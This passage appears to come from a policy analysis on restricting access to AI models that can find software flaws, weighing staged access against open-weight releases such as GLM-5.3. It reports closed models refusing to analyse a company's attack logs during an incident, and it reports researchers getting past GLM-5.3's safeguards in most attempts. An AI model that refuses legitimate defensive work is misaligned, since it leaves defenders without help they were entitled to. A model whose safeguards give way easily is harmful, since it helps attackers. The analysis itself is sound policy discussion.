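Information about flaws can also escape while the model stays restricted. By November, thousands of reported flaws had no recorded fix, and any of those reports could leak or be stolen from the maintainers who held them. Attackers can learn about flaws from published fixes too, as Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox showed. Some of Glasswing's discoveries therefore become available to people who will never pass Anthropic's vetting.

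### When a restriction stops a defender

Hugging Face's response to that break-in shows how restricting access to models can hurt defenders. After closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, the company's security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and rebuilt a timeline of around 17,600 events. The stolen passwords in the logs never left the company's systems, an advantage no closed model could have offered.

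OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which may help in the next incident, but vetting has to happen before an attack to be useful. Hugging Face shut the intruder out two days after the break-in began. Under Anthropic's present rules, a company that applied for Defense Access on the day a similar attack began could still be waiting for an answer when the attack ended.

This is the best-documented substitution of 2026, and the user who switched was a defender. We know much less about attackers because few confirmed attacks have used open-weight models. Uren thinks the OALABS attacker could have got the same results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine. That is plausible, but the attacker had no need to try Qwen.

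Defenders outside Glasswing also had other ways to find flaws. The security firm Aisle said in June that its own system beat Mythos in several tests. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai cited the exclusion of smaller teams as a reason to publish GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a few companies' closed models. Z.ai gains from that argument, but MDSec's minimum of three licences shut out small testers in the same way. Anthropic's October tiers partly address the complaint.

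### Is restriction an unwinnable battle?

Tom Uren, who writes the Risky Business newsletter, argued on 26 June that dangerous models could not be kept from bad actors. He wrote that open-weight models were already very useful to expert attackers, and that strong safeguards would not help much because legitimate testing and criminal hacking look the same without more context. He argued that governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

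He was slightly early about Mythos. When he wrote, the strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated far below Mythos Preview. About nine weeks later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Its safeguards proved weak despite the two weeks of extra work. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals while developing their Firefox attacks.

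Uren's point about context is a stronger argument against blanket refusals than against staged access. If a request doesn't reveal whether the user has permission, the developer has to find out some other way, most obviously by checking the user. Hugging Face needed a provider that knew who it was. A model that refused less often for all users would also have helped its analysts, but it would have helped the attacker in the OALABS logs too.

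Uren makes a good case for temporary measures in the same newsletter. He compares police action against malware services to mowing a lawn, because the services grow back, but he still thinks it's worthwhile. Criminals moved to the infostealer Rhadamanthys when police took down its rivals, then had to spend time rebuilding their methods when police took down Rhadamanthys too. A delay that sets attackers back five months can be worthwhile for the same reason, provided it doesn't set defenders back more.

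UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but accept that comparable models have now arrived. Defenders can also regain a head start when closed models improve. By October the leading closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, so vetted defenders could again use better models than attackers could download. How long this continues depends on the lag, which developers of closed models don't control.

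Export bans on frontier models, which Uren also doubts, would have the same weakness as the rules on intrusion software. A ban could keep foreign customers from using an American company's service, but they could still use GLM-5.3, which a Chinese company has already published. Foreign hospitals and software maintainers would lose access to the American service along with foreign spies. A ban would therefore deny attackers only what the best closed model can do that the best open-weight model can't, and only until open-weight models caught up.

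The two sides agree more about defence than about access. Uren wants governments to improve security across public and private systems, and the argument for delay depends on somebody doing that work before the delay ends. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, so even Z.ai's two-week delay gave their developers time to ship two rounds of fixes. An organisation that takes three months to install a patch would have gained almost nothing from that delay.
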